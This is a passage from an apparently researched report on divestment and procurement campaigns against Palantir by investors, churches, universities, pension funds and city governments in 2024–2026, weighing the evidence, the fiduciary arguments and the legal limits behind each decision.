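Only Storebrand and the Presbyterians said plainly that they objected to how Palantir's customers use its software. Their holdings came to $26.5 million at most. Soros Fund Management sold a stake of about $500 million by March 2021, but it had said only that it did not agree with Palantir's "business practices", according to AFSC.

Storebrand gave the most detailed explanation. It wrote that Palantir supplied Israeli forces with a predictive policing system that uses statistical profiles to identify Palestinians likely to carry out "lone wolf" attacks, so that the forces can arrest them first. Albanese made a similar allegation the following year, with thin evidence. Storebrand did not publish its own evidence. It also relied on a Norwegian government warning of March 2024, but that warning was about doing business in Israeli settlements, whereas Storebrand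 objected to Palantir supplying the security forces.

Palantir did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the sale, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. Karp had said he was proud to have worked with Israel after the Hamas attacks of October 2023.

In 2024 the Presbytery of Pittsburgh proposed that the investment committee of the Presbyterian Church (USA) talk to Palantir and General Electric during the next two seasons of shareholder meetings, then report back with "possible divestment recommendations". The church also asked Palantir's shareholders to support an independent report on how the company checks the human rights risks of its defence products, but the proposal failed on 3 June 2026. On 28 June the church's General Assembly voted unanimously to divest, according to The New Arab's *US Presbyterian Church votes to recognise Gaza genocide* (2026). By then the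 church had concluded that more talks would not change Palantir's position.

The assembly blamed Palantir and GE Aerospace together for contributing to violations in six places, from the United States to Yemen, according to Baptist News Global. That wording does not show which violations the assembly attributed to Palantir. Any sale may have come well after the vote. The recommendation told the church's foundation and pension board to sell at a "financially prudent time" and not to reinvest, according to the Palestine Justice Network's *Presbyterian Church (USA) Overtures for the 227th General Assembly*.

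### Reclassification

KBC's reason concerned Palantir's military revenue, which the company does not disclose clearly. KBC therefore decided to treat Palantir as earning more than 5 per cent of its revenue from military contracts. The policy sets that threshold for non-weapon products and services sold by companies outside the aerospace and defence sector, according to *Politika vyluceni pre fondy zodpovedneho investovania*, a document from KBC's Slovak bank, ČSOB.

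KBC was almost certainly right about the revenue. US government customers supplied 41 per cent of Palantir's sales in the third quarter of 2026, so the company would pass the threshold if an eighth of those sales were military. But the rule applies whoever the military customer is, and whether or not the software helped anyone commit a crime.

Degroof Petercam relied more on its own judgement. A spokesperson acknowledged that outside sustainability lists do not systematically ban Palantir but said the share had "no place in ESG investments". Argenta did not elaborate on its "sustainability reasons", but it went further than the other two Belgian firms by selling its Palantir shares from all its funds.

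Cardano's explanation is harder to interpret. In *Cardano responds regarding Palantir investments*, Kuiper (2026) wrote for the firm that it had reclassified "certain investments", which were no longer eligible for "some strategies and mandates". Cardano bases its policy on the OECD Guidelines and the UN Global Compact, which both cover human rights, so human rights may have been a factor. By the end of March, the firm had sold 5,888,014 shares and kept roughly 700,000, worth about $100 million at the same price. The sale came before the Business and Human Rights Centre asked the firm about Palantir on 1 May.

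### Why ABP sold

The Dutch civil service pension fund ABP had sold its Palantir shares by April 2026 but gave no specific reason. The investigative site Follow the Money revealed the holding in January, and worried members started a petition asking ABP to reverse the investment, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Pension fund ABP dumped US government bonds*. An ABP spokesman confirmed the sale but said only that the fund considers "returns, risk, costs" and sustainability when it invests, according to DutchNews' *Dutch civil service pension fund has ditched its Palantir stake* (2026). ABP would not discuss individual companies.

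El Boujdaini, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked the government about ABP's decision to leave Palantir "because of concerns about human rights", a reason ABP itself had not given (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026; translated from Dutch).

ABP may have had other reasons for the sale. *ABP gaat 10 miljard meer beleggen in Nederland* (Dekker and Doornekamp, 2024) reports that in 2024 ABP announced stricter sustainability criteria, which it expected to remove half the companies in its share portfolio. ABP was also moving money out of the US. DutchNews' *ABP pulls more US bonds, largest share of fund now in Europe* (2026) reports that the fund cut its holdings of US shares by 10 per cent in six months, to €101.8 billion, and sold most of its US government bonds. ABP may also have wanted to take its profit after Palantir's share price had more than doubled in a year.

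Public reports do not give the exact date when ABP sold its Palantir shares. The fund still owned them in autumn 2025, but they were missing from its latest list of investments in April. It could have sold them before the January story, in which case the petition cannot have caused the sale. ABP could settle this by publishing the date of the sale and the rule it applied.

### Public funds that kept their shares

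On 26 August 2026, 50 protesters in Minneapolis called on the Minnesota State Board of Investment to sell its Palantir holding. They valued it at $57 million, according to Threlfall, who covered the protest for the activist outlet Fight Back! News. The article does not include a reply from the board. In April, Minneapolis campaigners had asked the Swiss National Bank to sell its Palantir shares, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Minneapolis activists urge investors to take action on Palantir, citing human rights* (2026). The bank's stake was worth an estimated $1.1 billion.

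Two Ohio pension funds, one for public employees and one for teachers, also hold shares. Hammond writes that "both" have investments of $159,443,705, which is probably their combined total, since the two funds are very unlikely to own exactly the same amount. Hammond quotes neither fund.

The California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS) has faced more direct pressure. Teachers from Berkeley and other Californians travelled to its board meeting in Sacramento on 29 January 2026. One retired teacher argued that owning Palantir contradicts the fund's own policy of considering whether a company's products are "highly detrimental to human health". Moore puts the stake at nearly $624 million. A teachers' union in Eureka put it at $44.9 million in an appeal published by Lost Coast Outpost. The lower figure may be out of date, since the share price has risen so much. The union also wrongly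 described Lavender, the Israeli army's own targeting system, as Palantir's.

CalSTRS told Moore that it takes a long-term view and follows its investment policies. In the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CalSTRS responds regarding its investment in Palantir* (2026), it said that it had voted against Palantir's board for several years because the board lacked independence and some shares carried far more votes than others. These objections concern how the founders run the company, and the published reply does not mention ICE or Israel.

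### Fiduciary duty and the share price

Public funds usually defend their holdings by citing fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage. The argument is serious because trustees who sell shares to express a political view do so with other people's money. A pension fund's members include both supporters and opponents of deportations, and most of them cannot move their pensions elsewhere.

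New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, takes this position despite condemning ICE's conduct. A spokesman told Moore that the state fund, which held more than $413 million of Palantir, could divest only as a "last resort" and only for financial reasons. Selling on the basis of political beliefs, he said, "would be a violation of state retirement law and fiduciary duty". Raj Goyle and Drew Warshaw, who challenged DiNapoli in the 2026 Democratic primary, replied that the fund could move its money to an index fund without Palantir.

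Critics can also point out that fiduciary duty did not stop CalSTRS from selling its shares in two private prison companies in 2018. A fund's managers can treat human rights as a financial risk, as DiNapoli has begun to do. DiNapoli's fund warned Palantir in a letter of 23 January 2026, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NY State Common Retirement Fund responds regarding its investment in Palantir* (2026), that companies with controversial immigration work may face legal and reputational risks that reduce the value of their shares. The New York City comptroller's office made a similar argument in its *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, calling Palantir's decision to work for ICE's deportation arm, after refusing in 2020, a "stark reversal" that could affect long-term shareholder value.

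Funds that kept their Palantir shares have benefited from past returns. The share price more than doubled in each year from 2023 to 2025, rising more than eightfold overall. The shares cost less than $40 when Storebrand excluded the company in the third quarter of 2024 and about $178 at the end of 2025, so its $24 million stake would have more than quadrupled. But Storebrand managed about $92 billion, so the gain it missed was about 0.1 per cent of its assets.

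The share price could also fall a long way. The investor Michael Burry, who was betting that it would, argued that the shares were worth $46, which is 68 per cent below their price of $143.40 on 3 June 2026. If the price fell that far, CalPERS would lose about $500 million of its $734 million holding, but this is only 0.09 per cent of the whole fund. If the price doubled instead, the fund would gain 0.13 per cent.

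Neither side can therefore make much of a financial case about Palantir alone. CalPERS has a better argument about precedent. In an August 2025 document, it said that divestment reduces a fund's diversification, makes its returns more volatile and loses money. Excluding one company among hundreds has little of this effect, but a fund that agrees to every divestment request could end up excluding whole industries. Storebrand shows that an investor can manage a long list of exclusions by applying published rules, though its customers, unlike most public employees, can choose another firm.

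### Laws against boycotts of Israel

More than 30 US states have laws or executive orders against boycotts of Israel. Most require state contractors to promise not to boycott Israel, as the laws in Ohio and Minnesota do. Illinois went further in 2015 and required its public pension funds to sell shares in companies that boycott Israel.

These laws do not obviously prevent a pension fund from selling shares in Palantir, which is an American company. A fund that sold because of ICE, or because of a limit on military revenue like KBC's, would face even less legal risk. The risk is greater if trustees adopt the language of the BDS campaign, because opponents could then argue in court or in the legislature that the sale was part of a boycott. A private asset manager that excluded Palantir over Israel might also lose business from states with strict laws.

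The published replies from California and New York rely on fiduciary duty and investment policy, not on these laws. New York's position is also awkward because in 2021 its fund sold its Unilever shares under a policy against boycotts of Israel, after the company's Ben & Jerry's brand decided to stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The fund could say it considered the boycott a financial risk, but campaigners could say the same about Palantir's work for ICE.

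### Whether owners can do more by voting

A fund that keeps its shares can question managers, vote against directors and support other shareholders' proposals, but it loses those powers if it sells. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for all three shareholder proposals at Palantir's June 2026 meeting, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review at software developing firm*, although the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds in response to human rights and governance* counts only two. The three proposals were for the Presbyterians' report on defence products, a human rights impact assessment and disclosure of political spending.

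All three proposals failed. The founders could hardly have lost, because a special class of shares gives Karp, Thiel and Cohen 49.999999 per cent of the votes between them, however many ordinary shares they sell. The proposal for a human rights assessment, from the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, won 12.47 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that works with the sisters, calculated that 56 per cent of votes from outside the company were in favour.

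The group estimated that figure by excluding insiders' votes, which it assumed all went against the proposal. If the estimate is right, insiders cast about 78 per cent of all votes. CalPERS, New York City's five pension funds, the Illinois treasurer and the British asset manager L&G backed the proposal.

Many pension funds have less say than this suggests, because when a fund invests through an outside manager's index fund, the manager often votes on its behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode, which all run index funds, together own over 22 per cent of Palantir. A report by the campaign group Majority Action, cited by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, found that BlackRock and Vanguard opposed all or nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025. Their votes on the human rights assessment are not known.

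Palantir's board argued that an assessment would produce no "materially useful information", and the company says confidentiality agreements prevent it. The sisters answered that the company could leave out confidential details, and they submitted the proposal again in October 2026. Sister Susan Francois, one of the order's leaders, told Global Sisters Report that winning was not the only aim, because a strong vote could bring Palantir back to talks about its own human rights policies.

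Voting is a weaker alternative to selling at Palantir than at most companies, because shareholders cannot in practice outvote the founders and replace the board. Votes against the founders can embarrass them but, like divestment, mainly send a public signal. Talking to the company may at least produce information, since New York's fund got Palantir to discuss its letter, although Storebrand could not get a reply. Funds that choose to talk would be more convincing if they said what answer would make them sell.

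### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In October 2026 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to divest from companies with "severe and consistent involvement" in what its order calls the genocide of the Palestinian people. According to AFSC, the order names Palantir, GE Aerospace and Lockheed Martin as the first three. AFSC does not say how much the city had invested in any of them.

In May 2021, the council rejected a related order to review the city's contracts with companies such as Hewlett Packard, after more than 300 people testified over nearly seven and a half hours, according to The Algemeiner's *Cambridge, Mass., Rejects BDS Resolution After Contentious Council Meeting* (2021). The city had not had a contract with Hewlett Packard since 2014.

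By 2026 two cities near Cambridge, Medford and Northampton, had divested from companies they linked to the war in Gaza, according to BINJ's *Somerville Council Vows To Implement Popular Call For Divestment* (2025). In neighbouring Somerville, voters passed a non-binding divestment measure in November 2025, and the council then voted nine to two to work towards a binding one within a year.

Somerville's councillors then had to decide which companies the boycott ordinance should cover. Campaigners feared that a rule based on findings by international bodies might cover no companies, because courts take years to decide whether a state has committed genocide. They wanted the mayor to consult AFSC's database of companies, according to The Somerville Times' *Somerville boycott ordinance introduction*. That would be quicker, but it would give AFSC, which is campaigning for divestment, a say in choosing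 the companies. Cambridge avoided some of this difficulty by naming its first three companies in the order.

The sums are probably too small to matter to Palantir. When Portland, Maine, voted in 2024 to divest from a list of about 80 companies over Gaza, Mayor Mark Dion told the council he had no "fantasy" of changing the economics of the arms trade. WBUR (2024) reported that he voted yes "to send a signal" and hoped it might encourage the state's members of Congress to speak up.

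## Universities

Two universities in San Francisco have sold Palantir shares since 2024, but no university appears to have ended any of its ties with the company since the week of action. A university can buy Palantir's software, own its shares, help it recruit in return for sponsorship, or work with it on research and teaching. Different people usually control these ties. Hospital managers may sign the software contract, while trustees oversee the endowment and a department or student club invites the recruiters. Students who persuade one group often have to start again with another.

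### What ties universities have

Software contracts are the hardest to confirm. AFSC's February 2026 map includes Johns Hopkins, Rutgers and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, but the announcement did not describe their ties to Palantir. AFSC also includes campuses where Palantir typically recruits or has a research contract, so a university can appear on the map without having bought any software. UConn's *FOI #26-424* records a request to UConn Health, the University of Connecticut's medical centre, for any contract with Palantir since January 2020, but the request does not show that one exists.

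Endowments are almost as opaque. Stanford does not disclose its individual holdings. Protesters there pointed out that venture capital funds they consider close to the university, including Thiel's Founders Fund, invested early in Palantir, according to The Stanford Daily's *Student protests call on Stanford to divest from Palantir* (2026). That does not establish that Stanford's endowment put money into those funds, or that the funds still own the shares. The link cited in a letter campaign at Yale is also indirect. According to Action Network's *Yale Corp Divest from Palantir and ICE Tech*, Yale uses an outside investment firm that manages a stake in the company behind an ICE detention centre for children.

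In March 2026 about 30 Cornell students attended a private Palantir recruitment event, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Palantir Hosts Invite-Only Recruitment Event Requiring IDs and NDAs* (2026). They had to show identification, sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their backpacks at the front of the room, and more than five campus police officers stood in the hallway. A student association also invited Palantir to the 2026 careers forum at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. CLADS's *Condemnation of Palantir’s participation at the EPFL Forum* objected on behalf of a campaign for academic freedom and 14 other groups.

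The best-documented academic ties involve events and teaching, not research contracts. In April 2026 Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs co-hosted a forum with the Palantir Foundation, a think tank run by several of the company's senior executives. The organisers did not publicise it online and invited only selected students, according to *Palantir Comes to Campus* (2026), a magazine article by a Yale student who attended, reposted on QOSHE. At Stanford, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, taught a computer science course in 2025. Thiel taught one there on start-ups in 2012.

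### The week of action on campus

The BDS committee's call to action covered universities' contracts, partnerships and shares, and Hammond listed endowments among the campaign's targets. The call did not mention recruiting, although organisers could count a sponsorship deal as a partnership. The wider campaign does address recruiting. Action Network's *From Minneapolis to Gaza, Purge Palantir!*, the invitation to an online workshop in March 2026, listed recruiting among Palantir's local ties, and Purge Palantir's website has a "Graduation Pledge".

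No published account of 29 September to 1 October appears to describe a protest on a campus, though small ones may have gone unreported. That week would have been a good time to find recruiters, since September is a busy month for careers fairs at US universities, but the unions and health campaigners who brought most of the crowds had little reason to go to a campus.

The best-documented campus protest of 2026 took place at Stanford on 21 January, eight months before the week of action. More than 100 students, faculty and staff, some carrying "Purge Palantir" signs, walked out directly after a vigil for victims of ICE raids. The university did not respond to The Stanford Daily's request for comment.

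### The 2019 pledge and the lost sponsors

In the first big student campaign, in September 2019, groups at 17 US universities asked students to pledge not to work for Palantir while it worked with ICE. #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019) describes students putting up posters at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, leafleting a careers fair at Harvard and projecting the campaign's slogan onto a building at Berkeley. *Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology* (Kesslen and Ingram, NBC News, 2019) reports that Cat Jeon stood beside Palantir's recruiting table at Duke and asked other students, "Do you know they work with ICE?"

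AFSC's figure of over 1,200 signatures averages about 70 per university. By November the total had passed 2,500, according to a student coalition statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Students From California to Cambridge Protest Palantir’s Involvement With ICE*. That is slightly more people than Palantir employed a year later. Both totals come from organisers, and neither shows how many signatories would otherwise have applied for a job at Palantir.

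Beyond collecting signatures, students at 16 universities in the US and Britain joined a day of action that November, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Duke students protest Palantir on #NoTechforICE student day of action* (2019). At Duke, they called on the university to restrict Palantir's recruiting and to press the company to stop working with ICE, but Palantir continued that work. A Palantir spokesperson had told the newspaper that Duke was one of ten universities where the company concentrated its recruiting.

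According to AFSC, UC Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Brown and the University of Pennsylvania had removed Palantir as a corporate sponsor of their computer science and engineering departments by October 2021. This would be the pledge's most important result, but no university statement or student newspaper report seems to confirm it. AFSC says the removals came after the pledge but does not show that the pledge caused them, and a company can also disappear from a list of sponsors because it has stopped paying.

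Academics and professional groups acted faster. AFSC records that a privacy law conference at Berkeley dropped Palantir's sponsorship in June 2019 after 140 academics signed a letter. Two months later the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest conference for women in computing, did the same after a petition with 200 signatures. Conferences depend on their speakers and attendees, so 200 of them can put more pressure on a conference than 200 students can on a university.

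Stanford may have ended a sponsorship deal with Palantir by 2021, but one of the company's top executives was teaching computer science there in 2025.

### San Francisco State University

San Francisco State University is the clearest case of a university investor selling Palantir shares under a rule that students helped to write. In spring 2024, students protesting over Gaza camped on campus for nearly three weeks. They wanted the university to cut all financial and academic ties with Israel. The university's president, Lynn Mahoney, refused to discuss measures aimed at one region but offered talks about investment policy, according to *Student Activism and ESG Investing* (Jackanicz, 2024). Jackanicz heads the SF State Foundation, which manages the university's endowment.

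Students, faculty advisers and foundation representatives met throughout the summer. They agreed that the foundation would not invest in companies that earn more than 5 per cent of their revenue from making weapons, in accounts where it can choose individual shares. The foundation adopted the new limits in an emergency email vote. In August its investment committee backed a wider human rights policy "pending approval from Students for Gaza", according to the SF State Foundation's *Investment Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024). The full board approved the changes on 12 December, according to KQED's *SF State Limits Investments in Weapons Manufacturers After Student Activists’ Push*.

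AFSC says the university sold shares in Palantir, Caterpillar, Lockheed Martin and Leonardo. Local News Matters' *SF State drops investments in arms makers in deal with pro-Palestinian students* (2024) reports instead that the foundation sold shares in Palantir and Leonardo and a bond issued by Lockheed Martin, but excluded Caterpillar under an older policy against fossil fuels. The whole portfolio was worth $163 million. The foundation does not seem to have published the size of its Palantir stake, but Jackanicz described its exposure to weapons companies as "extremely limited".

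A rule about weapons manufacturing does not obviously cover a software company, though Karp's phrase "our weapons software" would help the foundation argue that it does. The foundation told Local News Matters that the companies it divested from did not meet its human rights standards, so it may have relied on the new human rights language as well.

Mahoney's insistence on a rule that applied everywhere made the sale easier to defend. By her own account to the board in September, various groups had praised the process, "including the Jewish community" (SF State Foundation, *Board Meeting Minutes*, 2024). A year later, seven of the students asked the University Corporation (UCorp), a separate body with its own investments for the university, to divest from companies linked to war crimes and surveillance. UCorp's *Finance Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the committee thanked them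 and agreed to share a summary of its investment strategy.

### The University of San Francisco

The University of San Francisco (USF), a private Jesuit university in the same city, announced in spring 2025 that it would sell its direct holdings in Palantir, L3Harris, GE Aerospace and RTX by 1 June. KQED called it "a rare win" for pro-Palestinian students. The university said the four companies made up less than 0.5 per cent of an endowment of about $566 million:

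- 0.5 per cent of $566 million = $2.83 million for all four companies
- $2.83 million ÷ 4 = about $708,000 for each, on average

AFSC gives the share as 0.5 per cent, but the university said it was "less than" that, so both sums are upper limits. USF has not said how much of the money was in Palantir.

AFSC presents the sale as part of an overhaul "in response to student demands". The university's interim president, Fitzgibbons, disagreed, writing in *Message From USF President on Investment Changes* that the trustees' investment committee "denied everything" the students had asked for, although it agreed to move the two accounts containing "the objectionable securities" into index or mutual funds. A spokesperson told Jewish Insider that this was the only change and that the new funds would have similar investment strategies (*USF divests from Israel-related companies, denies connection to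 anti-Israel protests*, 2025).

The students probably had more influence than Fitzgibbons acknowledged. The university had set up a task force on its investments after negotiations to end their 2024 encampment, and the committee moved the accounts the students had complained about. But their occupation of the library on 29 April 2025 cannot have caused the decision. Alia Sky, a law student who helped lead the campaign, told supporters that the university had decided in February but had not informed them until the occupation.

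The larger problem for campaigners is that USF may still own Palantir through the funds it bought instead. An index fund that follows the S&P 500 includes the company. By June 2025 the endowment had grown to $603 million, with 40 per cent, or about $241 million, in US shares, according to the University of San Francisco's *Endowment and Investment Management*. If all of that were in an index fund with half a per cent in Palantir, USF would own about $1.2 million of the company, more than the average direct stake it sold. The actual funds may hold less, or none. But the university has said it will no longer be able to choose individual shares, so it has also given up the simplest way of excluding Palantir in future.

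San Francisco State kept that ability, so its smaller endowment is the better model for the campaign, even though USF's announcement named more American defence companies.

### Why universities refuse

KQED reported in 2025 that most universities refused outright when students asked them to divest over Gaza, and that others, including UC Berkeley and Brown, considered it before declining. Their explanations generally concern Israel or weapons companies as a group, but a petition against Palantir would be subject to the same rules.

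Many universities argue that they should stay neutral. In June 2026, Smith College in Massachusetts rejected a proposal to divest from Israel on the grounds that its endowment should not address global events, according to *Smith College shuts down pro-Palestinian students’ ‘femi-genocide’ divestment demands* (2026) in The College Fix, a conservative news site. In October, Princeton's trustees repeated their "strong presumption against dissociation", the university's term for cutting financial ties. They advised the committee that reviews dissociation petitions to quickly dispose of any that could not win campus consensus, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Trustees advise dissociation committee to ‘quickly dispose’ of some petitions* (2026).

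Students reply that keeping the shares is also a choice. Juhae Song, an organiser of the Stanford walkout, said that "institutional silence is anything but neutral". Stanford's investment policy allows divestment over genocide, apartheid and some other abuses, so the university already accepts that some investments are wrong. Organisers argued that Palantir's work violates the policy. But the policy does not require divestment, and Stanford would first have to accept the organisers' account of what Palantir does.

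Princeton's test is harder to meet because disagreement on campus counts as a reason to keep the shares. The guest essay *Divestment and moral education* (The Daily Princetonian, 2026) answered that a university has a duty to explore petitions even if they fail. The trustees' worry about division is still reasonable. After USF's sale, Tye Gregory, who leads a Bay Area Jewish community organisation, told Jewish Insider that the economic effect was "negligible" but that the celebrations had harmed Jewish students. Roger Feigelson, director of USF's Jewish student centre, saw no effect on the climate for them. A petition based only on Palantir's work for ICE might divide a campus less, but it would leave out what many organisers care about most.

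Other universities say they do not pick individual shares. When students asked whether California State University, Long Beach, was supporting the war in Gaza through its investments, Apel (2024), a vice-president there, wrote in *Statement on Divestment* that "the short answer is no" and explained that the university buys blended funds.

This explains how a university can own Palantir shares without having chosen them, but it doesn't show that the university owns none. A university can still move to a fund that excludes the company, as the graduate employees' union at Michigan did, or ask its fund managers to change their holdings. Jackanicz said his foundation would try the second approach. Both are slower than selling shares directly, and a small endowment may have little influence over a large fund.

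The University of California has also argued that there is no clear place to stop divesting. In May 2024 its chief investment officer, Jagdeep Singh Bachher, put the cost of avoiding war-related companies at about $32 billion of its $175 billion portfolio, or 18 per cent. Daily Bruin (2026) reported that in March 2026 he told the university's governing board he could argue for selling "everything we own in the United States" because the country starts wars. This objection is strong against a vague demand but much weaker against a request to exclude one named company, or against San Francisco State's 5 per cent rule.

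Defenders of campus recruiting usually argue that students should choose their own employers. Some students clearly want to work in defence technology. The Stanford Daily reported strong interest in the field on campus, and a student association invited Palantir to EPFL. The pledge is compatible with free choice, because students who take it agree to turn the company down without stopping anyone else from applying. The limits on recruiting that the Duke protesters demanded would restrict that choice. Cornell's event was a poor example of free choice, because students who had signed a non-disclosure agreement could not freely tell their classmates what they had heard.

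### Since the week of action

AFSC's list of wins, which runs to November 2026, includes no university decision after the protests. The latest university entry is USF's announcement in May 2025. The list could be missing quiet changes to recruiting or research agreements, but campaigners would have good reason to publicise a sale or a cancelled contract.

Most known decisions since then have kept existing rules in place. Princeton's trustees restated their presumption against cutting ties. At UCLA, Chancellor Julio Frenk asked the undergraduate student government to amend or remove its bylaws on divestment from companies associated with the Israeli military. The students refused on 24 November, according to the Daily Bruin's *USAC rejects university’s request to remove divestment-related bylaws* (2026), which kept the bylaws but did not commit the university to divest. Berkeley's students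 had voted in spring 2026 for their university to divest from weapons companies, and officials there "shrug off" the result, according to The College Fix's *UC Berkeley has no interest in weapons divestment* (2026).

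## City governments and companies: London, Chicago, Coles and Westpac

AFSC's list of wins for 2026 includes decisions by two cities and two Australian companies. Of the four, only the supermarket chain Coles has publicly confirmed it is leaving Palantir. London's mayor blocked a police contract in May but has since invited the company to bid again. Chicago's mayor signed an order that may never exclude Palantir, and the bank Westpac will not say whether it is leaving. The cities needed legal grounds to refuse to buy from Palantir, whereas a private company can usually let a contract lapse for any reason.

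### London: the approval the police did not get

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, wanted to use Palantir's software to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. The contract was for £25.3 million in 2026–27, with an optional second year at £24.8 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir*. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a letter to the deputy mayor for policing, the Met's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), wrote that ten people take around eight hours to check about 50 names across 50 intelligence reports, and that one person could do it in an hour with the software.

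The Met cannot sign such a large contract alone. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) oversees the force, and its internal rulebook, the scheme of delegation, reserves some decisions for the deputy mayor. For example, the deputy mayor must approve the transfer of any contract worth £500,000 or more to another supplier, according to MOPAC's *PCD 1824 novation and subcontracting approval changes*. The Palantir contract was 100 times that size. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, said in a statement quoted in Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026) that the scheme also required the Met to submit its procurement strategy for approval. The force skipped that step and asked for approval of the contract itself.

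If the deputy mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, had seen the strategy first, she could have told the Met to invite several bids. By the time the Met wanted to award the contract, she could only accept or refuse a single offer, and she refused it on 20 May. MOPAC also objected that the Met had dealt with only one supplier and had not shown that the deal was good value.

The Met disputed this. Jukes wrote that a MOPAC representative had attended the 31 March meeting where the force's executives endorsed the purchase, and that the Met sent MOPAC the papers two days later. Attendees had agreed to seek MOPAC's approval in parallel, to save time. The Met had chosen Palantir from a government framework, a catalogue of suppliers already vetted by a central agency, after a desk review found only one suitable service. Jukes objected most to MOPAC's phrase "clear and serious breach", because it might suggest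 that the Met had broken the law when the disagreement was over MOPAC's own scheme.

This account shows that MOPAC knew about the purchase for weeks, but it does not show that the deputy mayor had approved the strategy. The Met's commissioner had acknowledged a "misalignment" over that approval in a report to a board meeting the day before Jukes wrote, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*.

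MOPAC also had a reasonable point about value. The Met expected the software to save £75.5 million over two years, about £25 million more than it cost. But if another supplier could have done the same work for £40 million, the net saving would have been £35 million, and a competition is a better way to find that out than buying from a catalogue. But after the contract was refused, Jukes wrote that the Met now had to find about 500 front-line posts to cut, because it could no longer make those savings in its back offices.

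### The remark about London's values

The Palestine Solidarity Campaign linked the refusal to its own lobbying, according to Palestine News Network's *PSC welcomes London Mayor’s decision to block Met police contract with Palantir* (2026). Campaigners had some reason to think they had succeeded, because a spokesperson for Khan had voiced concern before the decision about public money going to firms that "act contrary to London's values".

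That remark became the basis of Palantir's lawsuit. Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, accused Khan of "putting politics over public safety". In July the company's lawyers told the High Court that MOPAC had unlawfully considered Palantir's "values and ethics", which MOPAC denied (Reuters, *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’*, 2026). The judge set a trial for January 2027. At a later preliminary hearing, the court heard that the messages of Khan and 16 other people would be searched for evidence (Winson, *Mayor of London will have text messages and emails searched*).

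The trial will not take place because the two sides settled on 14 October and withdrew their allegations (Koopman, 2026, *Khan climbdown*). In a joint statement, MOPAC said it had not based its decision on Palantir's values and acknowledged that reports of the spokesperson's remark "could have incorrectly created the impression" that it had. *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (Prinsley, 2026) goes further than the statement, reporting that Khan admitted his office had created that impression. It puts the cost to taxpayers at up to £3.3 million. Tom Watson, a Palantir senior vice-president and former Labour deputy leader, welcomed the correction and complained of "extreme provocation from highly organised pressure groups".

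The refusal stands, but Palantir may bid in a new competition for the work. The Met was already using Palantir's software, and still does, in a pilot that searches data on the force's own staff for signs of misconduct. In June the mayor's office let the Met extend the pilot for at least 12 months, for £2 million, while it looks for a long-term supplier, according to *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026). That is about a twelfth of what the blocked contract would have cost per year. AFSC mentions neither the extension nor the settlement in its entry on London.

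Because the case ended early, no court decided whether MOPAC could have refused Palantir over its values. British procurement law lists the grounds for excluding a supplier, which include certain criminal convictions, threats to national security and serious professional misconduct. Public bodies must compare bids using criteria that relate to the contract. The Local Government Act 1988 also bars councils from considering a contractor's political affiliations or the countries where it does business.

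A public body can therefore reject Palantir because its bid is expensive or insecure, or because the contract would be hard to get out of. Ministers are planning a new NHS contract mainly for a reason of this kind, over-dependence on one supplier. Rejecting the company for its work with ICE or Israel would be much riskier, especially while no court has found that Palantir itself broke the law. MPs can be blunter because they do not award contracts. In June a parliamentary committee wrote of a "clear mismatch with UK values", Reuters reported.

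### Chicago: a rule for future contracts

On 26 August 2026, Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, signed an executive order on ethical procurement to establish a legal ground for refusing contractors before he refused any. It requires contractors to certify that in the previous five years they have not committed a "public integrity violation", broken anti-discrimination rules or stolen wages, according to WTTW News' *Mayor Johnson Signs Executive Order Targeting Firms Profiting From Immigration Raids* (2026).

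News reports on the order do not define a "public integrity violation". The term usually means corruption, such as bribing an official or rigging a bid, and Chicago already bars firms convicted of such offences. The new rules are meant to let the city also refuse firms accused but not convicted of wrongdoing. Johnson gave the chief procurement officer 90 days, until about 24 November, to write the rules. Firms will have to disclose whether they earned more than $500,000 from governments or law enforcement agencies over five years, and whether anyone has investigated them for civil rights violations connected to that work. A 12-member task force will enforce the rules.

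AFSC describes the order as a bar on companies "implicated in mass deportation efforts" and says the mayor's team named Palantir as an example. WTTW's reports on the policy do not mention Palantir. Their main example is AECOM, an engineering company leading the modernisation of O'Hare Airport.

Palantir would have to make the disclosure if it bid for work, since it earns far more than $500,000 from the US government, but so would any firm that averages more than $100,000 a year from public customers. To refuse Palantir, the city would need a violation, or an accusation that the city's rules treat as serious enough. Selling software to ICE is legal, and calling it a breach of public integrity would stretch the term a long way. A civil rights investigation would be a better basis, but the lawsuits over ICE's data have targeted federal agencies, and letters from members of Congress to Palantir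 are not investigations of that kind.

The city council has been more cautious than AFSC's description suggests. On 22 September a committee unanimously backed an ordinance that would write part of the order into city law, and the full council was due to vote the next day. The ordinance would require disclosure but would not ban companies that work for DHS, ICE's parent department. Its author, Daniel La Spata, said of a ban, "Whether we should do that is a question for another day", according to WTTW News' *Key City Panel Advances Push to Force Firms to Disclose* (2026).

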